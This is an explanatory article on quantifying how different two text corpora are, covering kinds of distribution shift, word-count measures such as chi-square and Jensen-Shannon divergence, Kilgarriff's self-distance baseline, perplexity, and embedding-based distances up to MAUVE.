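# Measuring how far apart two text corpora are, and why human judgements of similarity do not give a usable metric

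## What it means for one text collection to differ from another

A distance measure for text is a rule that takes two collections of writing and returns one number for how different they are. Linguists want such numbers to judge whether a finding from one collection holds for another. People who build language software want them because a model's accuracy usually falls when it is used on text that differs from its training text. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift, and they often report how much a model's accuracy fell under a shift without reporting how large the shift was.

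If the distance between two collections is measured by how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained on one and tested on the other, the result can depend on the model. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained several language models for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a piece of writing is favourable or unfavourable. They trained the models on film reviews from the website IMDb and tested them on Amazon product reviews and on tweets. BERT, a widely used model from Google, classified 90.2% of unseen film reviews correctly, 86.4% of the product reviews and 81.7% of the tweets, which puts the tweets more than twice as far from the film reviews as the product reviews are. Sentence-BERT, a relative of BERT adapted for comparing sentences, scored 87.6% on film reviews, 80.7% on product reviews and 84.0% on tweets, which puts the product reviews further away.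 The figures are averages over ten training runs, and the gaps are larger than the spread between runs.

Older models had agreed on which test collection was harder. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained five models on 3,400 film reviews, and all five did worse on tweets than on Amazon reviews. But the gap ranged from 0.7 points for BERT to 13.5 for a support vector machine, a classifier that used weighted word counts.

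One can also compare the texts themselves. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and averaged the embeddings of each dataset. They then scored how closely the averages pointed in the same direction, with 100 for a perfect match. On their samples, IMDb reviews scored 47 against tweets and 37 against Amazon reviews, so the tweets were closer by this measure. The Amazon reviews are closer in average length, with 72 words to about 234 for IMDb reviews and 19 for tweets.

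### Corpora, distributions and domains

Adam Kilgarriff was a computational linguist whose papers from the late 1990s set out much of this subject. In *Using Word Frequency Lists to Measure Corpus Homogeneity and Similarity between Corpora*, he wrote that "a corpus is a collection of texts," and added that this definition mostly shows how varied corpora are. For measurement, a corpus counts as a sample of the texts that some process could have produced, such as the habits of everyone who posts on IMDb. Each possible text has some probability of being produced, and the full set of those probabilities is the distribution, which is never observed directly.

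The source is the data a model learned from, and the target is the data it has to handle. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines distribution shift as the two distributions being unequal, p_train ≠ p_test. This definition doesn't measure how large the difference is. For large language models, even the source is uncertain. Yuan and colleagues point out that these models were trained on huge amounts of public text, so it is unclear which test sets are new to them.

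A domain is a looser idea, a label that people attach to text by topic, genre, origin or style. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, divide natural domains into genres and sub-populations, and note that authors often use "domain shift" and "distribution shift" interchangeably. This causes problems because one dataset can hold many domains (the Amazon corpus that Yuan and colleagues used covers 29 product categories), and a shared label is weak evidence that two datasets are alike. SST-2, for example, also consists of film reviews, but in single sentences, and BERT scored lower on it (82.6%) than on product reviews in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues.

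### Changes in texts, in label frequencies and in what a label means

For a text x with correct label y, the joint probability p(x, y) equals both p(x)·p(y given x) and p(y)·p(x given y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor stays the same.

Covariate shift is a change in the texts that appear, while any given text would still get the same label. Moving from film reviews to tweets is roughly a covariate shift, as long as readers would judge a given sentence the same way in both. Li and colleagues remark that tweets rely more on emotion to convey an opinion, so the wording changes even when the opinion is the same.

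In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes, but the texts within each label look the same. *Embedding Projection for Targeted Cross-Lingual Sentiment* (2019) found that models trained on restaurant reviews tended to beat models trained on product reviews, and traced the gap to the different proportions of labels in the two training sets. Such a gap could easily be mistaken for an effect of domain.

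Concept shift occurs when the correct label for the same text changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so the right output of a translation system depends on where the reader lives. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) calls this "label shift", though most other authors call it concept shift. It counts disagreement between annotators as one cause.

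*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates what moves in each case. In simplified form:

| Kind of shift | Texts, p(x) | Label frequencies, p(y) | Texts within a label, p(x given y) | Label for a given text, p(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | changes | may change | changes | fixed |
| Label | changes | changes | fixed | changes |
| Concept | fixed | changes | changes | changes |

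The first column matters most for distance measures, because nearly all of them use only the texts. Label shift changes the texts as a whole. If complaints grow from a tenth of the reviews to half, for example, angry words become more common overall. Pure concept shift doesn't change the texts, so a measure that uses only them will show no distance, however badly the model now performs. Concept shift can also occur alongside a change in the texts, but *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* excludes that case because nothing would then remain fixed to learn from.

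### Why text is hard to measure

There is no agreed list of features for comparing texts. One could count words, word senses, relative clauses or topics, and each count may order the same corpora differently. Kilgarriff argued for counting words because two teams would probably get the same word counts for a corpus, but almost certainly not the same counts of grammatical constructions. He also hypothesised that there is "no linguistic distinction without a word frequency distinction". If this is true, word counts will indirectly reflect differences in grammar and style.

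Counting whole texts is useless for comparing corpora. Most sentences longer than a few words occur only once, and two random halves of the IMDb corpus will have practically no reviews in common. A measure based on the frequencies of complete reviews would therefore put those halves as far apart as film reviews and tax law. Every workable measure first breaks texts into pieces that recur or maps them to embeddings, and either step loses information.

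Sampling is also a problem, and a worse one for language than for most data. Word frequencies are very skewed, with the most common word about a hundred times as frequent as the hundredth. Words also come in clumps, since a text that mentions a topic once tends to mention it again. Kilgarriff (2001), in *Comparing Corpora*, showed that a standard significance test, the chi-square test, can therefore make two random halves of the same collection look like different kinds of English. The test compares a word's count in each corpus with the count expected if both were random draws from one pool of words. Kilgarriff took 820 long texts from the written part of the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, and randomly assigned half to each of two sub-corpora. If words occurred at random, the average score would have been 0.5. It was 18.76 for the ten most common words and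 stayed above 1 even for very rare words.

### Metrics, and what people want from a number

Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a distance d that meets four conditions for any distributions P, Q and R:

- d(P, Q) is never negative.
- d(P, Q) is zero when P and Q are identical, and only then.
- d(P, Q) = d(Q, P), which is symmetry.
- d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R), the triangle inequality: a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

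A divergence also measures the difference between two distributions, but it need not meet the last two conditions. People tend to assume the triangle inequality without noticing. It lets them reason that if B is near A and C is near B, then C cannot be very far from A. Subtracting the similarity scores of Yuan and colleagues from 100 gives distances that violate it. Amazon reviews are 14 from a second corpus of product reviews, and that corpus is 45 from IMDb. The two steps add up to about 59, but the direct distance from Amazon to IMDb is 63. Lost accuracy is not a metric either, because it can be negative. In the results of Qiu and colleagues, BERT, Sentence-BERT and a third model, RoBERTa, all scored higher on Yelp reviews than on the film reviews they had been trained on.

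Whether any of this matters depends on the task. The least demanding task is to detect whether two corpora come from different distributions. With enough text, a difference is nearly always found, as the British National Corpus experiment shows, so detection alone does little to show how large the difference is.

A measure ranks corpus differences well if it places the larger of two differences above the smaller, whatever its units. Kilgarriff and Rose, in *Measures for corpus similarity and homogeneity*, tested measures for this ability on corpora they had mixed in known proportions. They doubted that corpora in general have a single true order, since texts can be alike in one respect and unlike in another, and they also doubted that human intuition could supply one.

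Most users want a measure of corpus distance to predict how much a model's performance will drop when it moves from one corpus to another. The opening example shows a limit on such predictions. Tweets are farther away than product reviews for BERT but closer for Sentence-BERT. A number computed only from two corpora is the same whichever model one tests, so it must give the wrong order for one of the two models. A measure that included the model in the calculation could avoid this problem, but it would no longer describe the corpora alone. Kilgarriff and Rose recognised the problem in 1998, when they considered the cost of adapting software to a new kind of text. They wrote that a measure might predict that cost well for one system and badly for another, and that the only way to find out was to look at actual costs.

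### Self-distance

If a measure returns 8 for a pair of corpora, the four conditions cannot be used to judge whether that is a large difference. They concern distributions, and any two samples differ a little even when they come from the same distribution. Kilgarriff and several co-authors addressed this by measuring each corpus against itself. Kilgarriff and Salkie gave the earliest version of this method in *Corpus similarity and homogeneity via word frequency*, and warned that without it, comparing a uniform corpus with a varied one risks being meaningless.

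A corpus's self-distance measures how much its parts differ from one another. To calculate it, one cuts the corpus into slices, randomly divides them into two equal piles and measures the distance between the piles, then repeats this with new random splits and takes the average. A low value means the corpus is homogeneous. To compare two corpora, one measures the distance between a random half of each, which keeps the piles the same size as before and puts the result on the same scale as self-distance.

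Kilgarriff published such figures for twelve British sources of 200,000 words each, using a chi-square score over the 500 most common words. The *Guardian* newspaper had a self-distance of 3.92 and the *Independent* one of 4.44. The distance between them was 4.11, so by this measure the two papers differed no more than two piles of the same paper. The distance between the *Guardian* and the tabloid *Daily Mirror* was 11.41, far above the self-distance of either. A score of 8 is about the self-distance of the *British Medical Journal* (8.08) and more than the distance between a pop music weekly and a fashion magazine (5.84).

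Kilgarriff and Rose explain how to read the three numbers together. The version below follows Kilgarriff's 2001 paper, because the last two rows of the 1998 printing appear to contain a mistake. "High" and "low" are relative to the other entries in the same row.

| Self-distance of corpus 1 | Self-distance of corpus 2 | Distance between them | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | equal | same variety or varieties of language |
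| equal | equal | high | different varieties |
| high | low | high | corpus 2 is uniform and falls within the range of corpus 1 |
| high | low | higher | corpus 2 is uniform and falls outside that range |
| low | low | slightly higher | similar varieties |
| high | high | slightly higher | overlapping, with some varieties in common |
| high | high | low | impossible |

The case in the third row cannot be identified from the distance between the two collections alone. Kilgarriff and Salkie found an example when they compared ordinary books with a broader group of specialist and unpublished writing. The distance between the two was well above the self-distance of the books but very close to that of the broader group, so the books mostly fell within the broader group's range.

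The triangle inequality explains why the impossible row cannot occur. If corpus B lies close to a varied corpus A, it is close to both halves of A, A1 and A2. Since d(A1, A2) ≤ d(A1, B) + d(B, A2), the two halves cannot then be far apart. A corpus can be a little more like another than like itself, as the *Independent* was, but under a true metric its average self-distance cannot exceed twice its average distance to the other corpus. Kilgarriff's chi-square score is not a true metric, so the factor of two does not carry over exactly, though the reasoning does.

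The baseline matters just as much for newer measures. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared sets of questions that people had typed to chatbots, using MAUVE, which scores similarity from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning most alike. Random samples from the same pool scored 0.96 on average, against 0.61 for different groups of users and 0.54 for different periods. On BLEU, which scores overlap in wording, the random samples averaged only 0.57, and different groups of users scored 0.49. A reader who saw only the 0.49 would think the shift was far bigger than it was on that measure.

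The distance between random halves of a corpus can understate how varied the corpus is. If a large corpus of half software manuals and half sonnets is cut into many slices and split at random, each half will contain plenty of both, so the self-distance will be low even though the manuals and sonnets have little in common. Kilgarriff later changed the definition. *Corpus heterogeneity* (Kilgarriff, 2012), a message to a linguists' mailing list, describes grouping a corpus's documents into clusters and comparing the two most different parts. This method describes a corpus's variety better, but the random split is still the better baseline for a distance, because it estimates how far apart two samples from the same source will be by chance.

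## Distances computed from word counts and predicted probabilities

Many distance measures start from a table of how often each word occurs in the two corpora. There are several ways to reduce this table to one number, and they can give very different results on the same data. To compare them, suppose half the words in corpus P are "the" and half are "film", while half the words in corpus Q are "the" and half are "movie". The shares of "the", "film" and "movie" are then (0.5, 0.5, 0) for P and (0.5, 0, 0.5) for Q.

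### Chi-square

The chi-square score adds up one term for each word in each corpus:

χ² = Σ (o − e)² / e

Here o is the word's observed count and e is the count expected if both corpora used the word at the same rate. Suppose P and Q have 100 words each. "Film" occurs 50 times in P and never in Q, so the expected count is 25 in each. Both observed counts differ from the expected count by 25, so each adds 25²/25 = 25 to the score. "Film" contributes 50 in total, "movie" contributes another 50 and "the" contributes nothing, so the score is 100.

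Kilgarriff used the 500 most frequent words of the two corpora combined, because in trials with 10 to 5,120 words, 320 or 640 had worked best. He divided the chi-square total by the number of words compared to get the scores for British newspapers and magazines. This division does not correct for the length of the corpora. If P and Q double to 200 words each in the same proportions, chi-square also doubles, to 200. For two corpora of equal length N, the formula simplifies to N · Σ (p − q)² / (p + q), where p and q are a word's shares in the two corpora, so the score is proportional to N if the shares stay the same.

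Dividing by N would fix the toy example, but it would make short random samples of words from a single source look farther apart than long ones, because the chi-square between two such samples is about the same at any length. Kilgarriff compared only corpora of the same size. A rank correlation avoids the issue, since it uses only each word's position in the two frequency lists. But it gives far more weight to a word that falls from 400th to 500th place than to one that falls from first to third, even though a change among the most common words usually means more.

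Chi-square is better known as a significance test, but it works badly as one on corpora. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, pointed out that nobody chooses words at random, so the test's null hypothesis, that words are random draws, is always false, and with enough text the test will nearly always reject it. That is why random halves of the British National Corpus failed the test. A better test, based on ranks, limits the influence of any single text that repeats a word, but it doesn't help much. When Kilgarriff used it to compare a British and an American corpus, 3,418 of 5,733 words still differed significantly. Koplenig (2019) argues that corpus linguists should abandon this kind of testing.

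Chi-square can still serve as a distance, because a distance doesn't need a null hypothesis and only has to be larger when word frequencies differ more. It also gives common words more weight without letting them dominate the score. In the British National Corpus experiment, the ten most common words scored about 16 times as high as the rarest group, though they were thousands of times as frequent. Scores for different pairs of corpora are comparable only if the corpora are the same size and each comparison uses the same number of words.

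### Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence comes from information theory, which measures information in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The formula is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p · log₂(p / q)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits per word needed to encode text from P using a code designed for Q. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result. If P contains a word that Q lacks, such as "film", the divergence is infinite. Real corpora nearly always have such words, so in practice one has to smooth the counts by giving unseen words a small invented probability, and the result depends on the probability chosen. The Rényi divergence adds an adjustable parameter α. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) notes that it approaches the Kullback-Leibler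 divergence as α approaches 1.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing both corpora with their average, M. It uses the entropy H(P) = −Σ p · log₂ p, a measure of how unpredictable a randomly drawn word is:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

In the example, M is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with an entropy of 1.5 bits. P and Q each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the divergence is 0.5 bits. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, interpret the divergence as the average amount of information that one randomly drawn word gives about which corpus it came from. Half the time the word is "the", which gives no information. Otherwise it is "film" or "movie", which identifies the corpus and so gives 1 bit. The maximum divergence is 1 bit, for corpora with no words in common.

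### Vocabulary overlap

The Jaccard distance ignores frequencies and compares only the sets of words in the two corpora. It is 1 minus the ratio of shared words to words that occur in either corpus. P and Q share one word out of three, so their distance is 0.67. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (Shade and Altmann, 2023) also tests a version that divides the number of shared words by the size of the smaller vocabulary, which gives 0.5 here. Researchers often trim the vocabulary before computing the distance. Kashyap and colleagues removed very common function words and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest.

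### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. To compare two corpora, one can train a model on the source and see how well it predicts the target. The cross-entropy is the average number of bits of surprise per word:

cross-entropy = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ q(wᵢ given w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy. Kilgarriff's papers reverse this, calling it the log of the cross-entropy. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020) explains it as the weighted average number of possibilities the model is choosing between. A cross-entropy of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as an even choice among eight words. Perplexity ranges from 1 at best, when the model predicts every word with certainty, to infinity at worst, when it gives zero probability to a word that occurs.

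Kilgarriff and Rose built a symmetric distance from predicted probabilities. They divided each corpus into ten parts and trained ten models on it, leaving out a different part each time. Each model predicted a word from the two before it. Kilgarriff and Rose applied each of one corpus's models to a tenth of the other corpus, did the same in the opposite direction and averaged the 20 results. For self-distance, they applied each model to the part it had not seen. They called the choice of probability for unknown words critical and tried three methods of setting it. The distance took about 12 hours to calculate, compared with about a minute for word-count distances, and was worse at ordering corpora mixed in known proportions.

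### Which of these are metrics

The table shows each measure on the toy example. The cross-entropy is for a simple model that uses Q's word shares as its predicted probabilities, with no smoothing.

| Measure | 100 words in each corpus | 200 words in each corpus | Metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 100 | 200 | no |
| Kullback-Leibler, P from Q | infinite | infinite | no |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | its square root is |
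| Jaccard distance | 0.67 | 0.67 | between vocabularies only |
| Cross-entropy of P under Q | infinite | infinite | no |

Only the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is a metric, although Kashyap and colleagues call Jensen-Shannon "a formal metric". Suppose one corpus consists entirely of "film", another entirely of "movie", and a third is half and half. The first two are 1 bit apart, but each is only 0.31 bits from the mixed corpus. Those two distances add up to 0.62 bits, less than the direct distance, which breaks the triangle inequality. After taking square roots, the direct distance is 1 and the sum is 1.12, so the inequality holds. Chi-square also breaks it on these corpora. With 100 words in each, the direct distance is 200 and the sum is 133. Taking the square root never changes which of two pairs is farther apart, so the distinction matters only to someone who adds distances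 or infers one pair's distance from those of other pairs.

The Jaccard distance satisfies all four metric conditions for sets of words. But it is not a metric between distributions, because it is zero for two corpora that use the same words at very different rates. Cross-entropy is not a metric either, because it isn't zero when the two corpora match.

### How much text a reliable estimate takes

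The toy example treats the shares as known, but in practice they are estimated from a sample, and the skew in word frequencies makes the estimates poor. Zipf's law describes this skew. A word's frequency falls as a power of its rank, and falls faster among rare words. There are therefore very many rare words, and new ones keep turning up however much one reads. Many rare words will appear in one sample and not in another by chance, and every measure that includes them will count this as a difference.

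Gerlach and colleagues measured the error by repeatedly drawing two samples from a single distribution, that of English words in Google's collection of digitised books, so that the true distance was zero. With about 100,000 words in each sample, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A distribution without a long tail gave about 0.001 for samples of the same size. With the exponent that fits rare English words, their formula implies that halving the error takes about five times as much text, compared with twice as much for a distribution with a short tail. More sophisticated ways of estimating entropy reduced the error on real word frequencies, but did not make it shrink any faster as the samples grew. Even for whole years of Google's books, with around a billion words each, the error was about 10% of the measured distance. Gerlach and colleagues expect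 Kullback-Leibler divergence to behave the same way.

Altmann, Dias and Gerlach estimated in *Generalized Entropies and the Similarity of Texts* (2016) that computing a reliable Jensen-Shannon divergence requires about 100 million words. A typical book on Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books, has about 100,000 words.

One way out is to give rare words less weight. These physicists use a family of divergences that replaces the entropy above with

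H_α(P) = (Σ p^α − 1) / (1 − α)

At α = 1 this gives the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence (apart from the choice of units), and larger values of α put more weight on common words. At α = 2 the 100 most common words account for nearly all of the result, and the error is inversely proportional to the amount of text. Gerlach and colleagues recommend α = 2 for this reason. However, comparisons between periods can depend on how much rare words count, which the data alone don't determine. For example, English vocabulary changed less between 1850 and 1900 than between 1900 and 1950 at α = 1, but more at α = 2.

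Kilgarriff's limit of 500 words and Kashyap and colleagues' limit of 10,000 are cruder ways of doing something similar. A fixed word list has no endless tail of rare words, so the error falls at the normal rate, but the distance misses any differences between the corpora in words below the cut-off.

Differences in length cause a separate problem for vocabulary overlap. A longer text has more distinct words, even if it comes from the same source. Shade and Altmann showed that if one text is h times as long as the other, their Jaccard distance is at least

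(h^β − 1) / (h^β + 1)

where β describes how fast vocabulary grows with length. With β at about 0.56, a typical value for large English collections, a text ten times as long as another is at least 0.57 away from it, even if the same process produced both. Adding more text doesn't help as long as the ratio stays the same. The error in Jensen-Shannon also depends on the ratio of the lengths, but it disappears as both texts grow. When Shade and Altmann compared 10,000-word samples with samples up to ten times as long, Jensen-Shannon sorted books almost as well as before, and the Jaccard distance got steadily worse.

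Gerlach and colleagues get a baseline by drawing words at random from the two corpora combined. This accounts for rare words but not for the way words cluster within texts, so the baseline will usually be too low. Kilgarriff's self-distance accounts for both.

### A comparison on Project Gutenberg

Shade and Altmann tested the measures on 13,524 English books from Project Gutenberg. They reasoned that a good measure should usually give a smaller distance between two books by the same author than between two books by different authors, and likewise for subject and period. For each of the three criteria, they made ten test sets, each with 1,000 pairs of books from the same group and 1,000 from different groups. The score is the probability that a random same-group pair is closer than a random different-group pair, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

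| Measure | Author | Subject | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap, relative to the smaller vocabulary | 0.670 | 0.504 | 0.478 |
| Jaccard distance | 0.796 | 0.633 | 0.595 |
| Jensen-Shannon, α = 1 | 0.829 | 0.641 | 0.566 |
| Jensen-Shannon, best α | 0.874 | 0.675 | 0.571 |
| Angle between embeddings | 0.860 | 0.697 | 0.529 |

No measure was best on all three tasks. Word frequencies were best for authors, embeddings for subjects and plain vocabulary for periods. The period scores are weak evidence because the library does not record books' first publication dates, so Shade and Altmann had to guess them from the authors' dates of birth and death. They also chose the best α using the same test sets, which slightly inflates that row's scores. When they cut the books down to samples of 10 to 1,000 words, embeddings did better than word counts for both authors and subjects.

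The best values of α were between 0.6 and 0.8, which gives extra weight to rare words, but the estimates are least stable at those values. Altmann and colleagues calculated that a reliable estimate at α = 0.6 would require about 10²⁰ words. The measure can evidently sort books even when the estimates are far from the true values, because the error is similar for every book. That is good enough for ranking texts of similar length, but the error is a reason not to quote the number itself as a property of the authors or subjects.

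These were also single books, and a corpus of many short texts could behave differently. Language is less of a concern. Li and Dunn (2022), in *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages*, tested frequency-based measures in 39 languages by using them to predict register, the kind of situation a text was written for, and found the measures robust.

### What word counts leave out

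"Film" and "movie" mean the same thing, but P and Q would be just as far apart if the words were "film" and "plutonium". A paraphrase therefore looks like a large shift. Differences in spelling have the same effect. When Kilgarriff looked for the words that most consistently separated British from American writing, pairs such as "colour" and "color" were at the extremes of his ranking.

Word counts discard word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical counts. Counting sequences of two or three words recovers some of the order, but most sequences are rare, which brings back the sampling problem.

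Word counts also merge the different senses of a word, so "bank" in a finance corpus is counted as the same word as "bank" in a corpus about rivers. Kilgarriff argued that the surrounding vocabulary would still distinguish the corpora, since one will have more of "money" and "account" and the other more of "river" and "grassy". This argument works for "bank", but less well when a word takes on a new sense in the same surroundings, as when film reviewers start to use "sick" as praise. A classifier trained on older reviews could then misclassify the new ones, even though the word counts barely change.

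Word counts can also pick up differences that nobody meant to measure. The distance between Kilgarriff's samples of the *Guardian* and the *Independent* partly reflected their different dates. Many of the words that most separated the two were names such as "Romania", "Ceausescu" and "Blackpool", because the *Guardian* sample came from the weeks of the Romanian revolution and the *Independent* sample from the time of a Conservative Party conference.

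### Why low perplexity does not mean familiar text

Language models do take word order into account, and a large pretrained model is easy to apply to any text. It is tempting to treat its perplexity as a measure of how far a text is from what the model knows. The trouble is that cross-entropy is a sum of two things:

cross-entropy of P under Q = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The Kullback-Leibler term measures the mismatch between the corpora. The entropy term, H(P), measures how unpredictable the target text is in itself, and it would remain even if the model were perfect. Suppose a model has learned from a corpus in which one word makes up 90% of the text and another 10%. New text from the same source has a perplexity of about 1.38. A text that only repeats the common word comes from a different distribution, but it gets a better score, a perplexity of 1.11, because it is easier to predict.

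The same thing happens with real models. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to score English answers written by people and by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers had lower perplexity, even though ChatGPT did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2. This means GPT-2 found them more predictable, but it is not evidence that they were closer to the training data. In *Mixture-of-Skills* (2024), three pretrained models usually gave mathematical text lower perplexity than other kinds of data, yet mathematics was hard for them to learn by a separate measure. General language tasks had the highest perplexity and were the easiest to learn. High perplexity is also ambiguous, because it can come from a poorly trained model or from text with a varied vocabulary, as *Lexical and Statistical Analysis of Bangla Newspaper and Literature* (2026) notes.

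Text length and vocabulary size affect perplexity too. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports a short, fluent Chinese sentence with a perplexity of 17.21. Putting a long string of nonsense words in front of it lowered the perplexity to 5.85. Across datasets, longer texts had lower average perplexity. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* points out that a larger vocabulary by itself raises a model's perplexity, because the model has more words to spread its probability over.

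One can try to isolate the mismatch by estimating the entropy term and subtracting it from the cross-entropy. This requires a second model with the same vocabulary, trained on other text from the target corpus. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) uses the cross-entropy of such models to judge how repetitive medical notes are compared with general English. Much of the cross-entropy can therefore reflect how repetitive a text is rather than its distance from another corpus. The subtraction works only if both models are about equally good, and a small model trained on one corpus will rarely match a large pretrained one. Even if it did, the result would be a distance from all of the large model's training text, which may already include text from the target corpus.

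## Distances computed from embeddings and classifiers

Word counts treat "film" and "movie" as unrelated. An encoder, the neural network that turns a text into an embedding, usually produces similar embeddings for two texts that differ only in which of these words they use. Distances between embeddings therefore reflect similarities in meaning that word counts miss, but they also depend on the choice of encoder.

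### From texts to a cloud of points

An embedding of 768 numbers is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, just as a pair of coordinates is a point on a map. Running every text in two corpora through the same encoder produces two clouds of points in one space. As *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) notes, the number of dimensions doesn't depend on the length of the documents, so tweets and long reviews can share a space. A corpus distance measures how far apart the two clouds are.

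Which texts an encoder places close together depends on its training. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) gives the example of an encoder trained to place paraphrases together, which may not place a question near its answer because the two have very different wording.

Encoders also differ in how they reduce a text to one point. A language model produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), and an encoder can either keep the last token's list or average the lists for all tokens. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) replaced random tokens near the beginning of texts and found that a measure using only the last token did not detect the change. Averaging avoids this problem but discards information about how much the tokens within a text vary.

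### Distance between averages

The simplest method averages each cloud into a single point, its centroid, and compares the two centroids. One can take the straight-line distance between them or use the angle:

cosine distance = 1 − (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

This distance is 0 when the centroids p and q point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Yuan and colleagues reported similarity scores of this kind for film reviews, product reviews and tweets.

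Two very different sets of embeddings can have the same centroid. Suppose an encoder gives each review a single number, from 0 for the most hostile to 10 for the most enthusiastic. In a mild corpus, half the reviews are at 4 and half at 6, while in an extreme corpus, half are at 0 and half at 10. Both centroids are at 5, so the distance between them is zero, whether it is measured as a straight line or an angle. Yet no review in one corpus is close to any review in the other, and a model trained on the mild corpus would have had no examples of strong opinions.

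### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance takes the spread of the clouds into account. It fits a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, to each cloud and compares the two Gaussians. A Gaussian is fully described by its mean m and its covariance matrix C, which records how much the points vary in each direction and which dimensions vary together. *SynthTextEval* (2025) gives the formula for text:

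d² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The mild reviews have a standard deviation of 1 and the extreme ones 5, so d² is 0 + 16 and the distance is 4.

Many papers on text call this the Fréchet Inception Distance, after an image-recognition network called Inception, because computer vision researchers used it first.

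The Fréchet distance misses any difference that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. If six reviews in every eight were at 5, one at 3 and one at 7, the mean would be 5 and the standard deviation 1, so the distance from the mild corpus would be zero. CORAL, another measure in the survey by Kashyap and colleagues, compares only the covariances, so it gives zero for two corpora with the same covariance, however far apart their means are.

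Covariances also take a lot of text to estimate. Embeddings from GPT-2 Large, a common choice of encoder, have 1,280 dimensions, so each covariance matrix has 819,840 distinct entries, which researchers often estimate from a few thousand texts.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy compares individual pairs of texts, so it doesn't have to assume a bell shape. It needs a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two points are. If x and x′ are texts from one corpus and y and y′ are texts from the other, then

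MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

The maximum mean discrepancy is large when texts are more similar to others in their own corpus than to texts in the other one. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which a kernel maps the embeddings into another, usually higher-dimensional space, and the discrepancy is the distance between the two corpora's means in that space.

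A popular kernel is the Gaussian, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where the width σ sets how close two points must be to count as similar. With σ = 2, the mild and extreme corpora have an MMD² of 1.16. With σ = 100, all the reviews count as nearly identical and MMD² falls to 0.000004, so too large a width hides real differences. With σ = 0.1, MMD² is 1.00, but it would also be 1.00 between the mild corpus and a much closer one with reviews at 4.5 and 5.5, so too small a width makes small and large differences look the same.

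The kernel −‖x − y‖ has no width to choose. It gives the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between texts in different corpora, minus the average distance within each corpus. For the mild and extreme reviews, the energy distance is 10 − 1 − 5 = 4.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one cloud into the other, where work is the share of points moved times the distance they travel. The cheapest way to make the mild corpus extreme is to move the reviews at 4 to 0 and those at 6 to 10. Every review moves 4 units, so the distance is 4. Formally,

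W = min Σ γ(x, y) · ‖x − y‖

where γ(x, y) is the share of points that a plan moves from x to y, and the minimum is over all plans that turn one cloud into the other. Another version squares the distances and takes the square root of the total. Both are true metrics.

Finding the best plan is slow for large clouds in many dimensions, but in one dimension it only requires sorting both sets of points and pairing them in order. The sliced Wasserstein distance therefore projects both clouds onto a line in a random direction, calculates the one-dimensional distance, and averages over many directions.

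Kornhardt and colleagues apply slicing to a richer representation that keeps the points for all of a text's tokens. Each text is then a small cloud of points and a corpus is a cloud of these clouds, and they slice at both levels. Comparing two corpora of 5,000 texts each takes about a second once the encoder has processed the texts. The error bound they prove shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of texts, so halving it takes 16 times as many texts. In their experiments, the estimates had largely settled by about 5,000 texts.

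### MAUVE

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, set out to measure how closely machine-written text resembles human text, but their method works for any two corpora. It has five steps:

1. Turn every text in both corpora into an embedding. Pillutla and colleagues used GPT-2 Large.
2. Pool all the points and sort them into clusters of nearby points.
3. Count what share of each corpus falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P and Q.
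4. Mix the histograms in varying proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. For each λ between 0 and 1, plot a point with the coordinates exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c · KL(P‖R)).
5. Take the area under the resulting curve.

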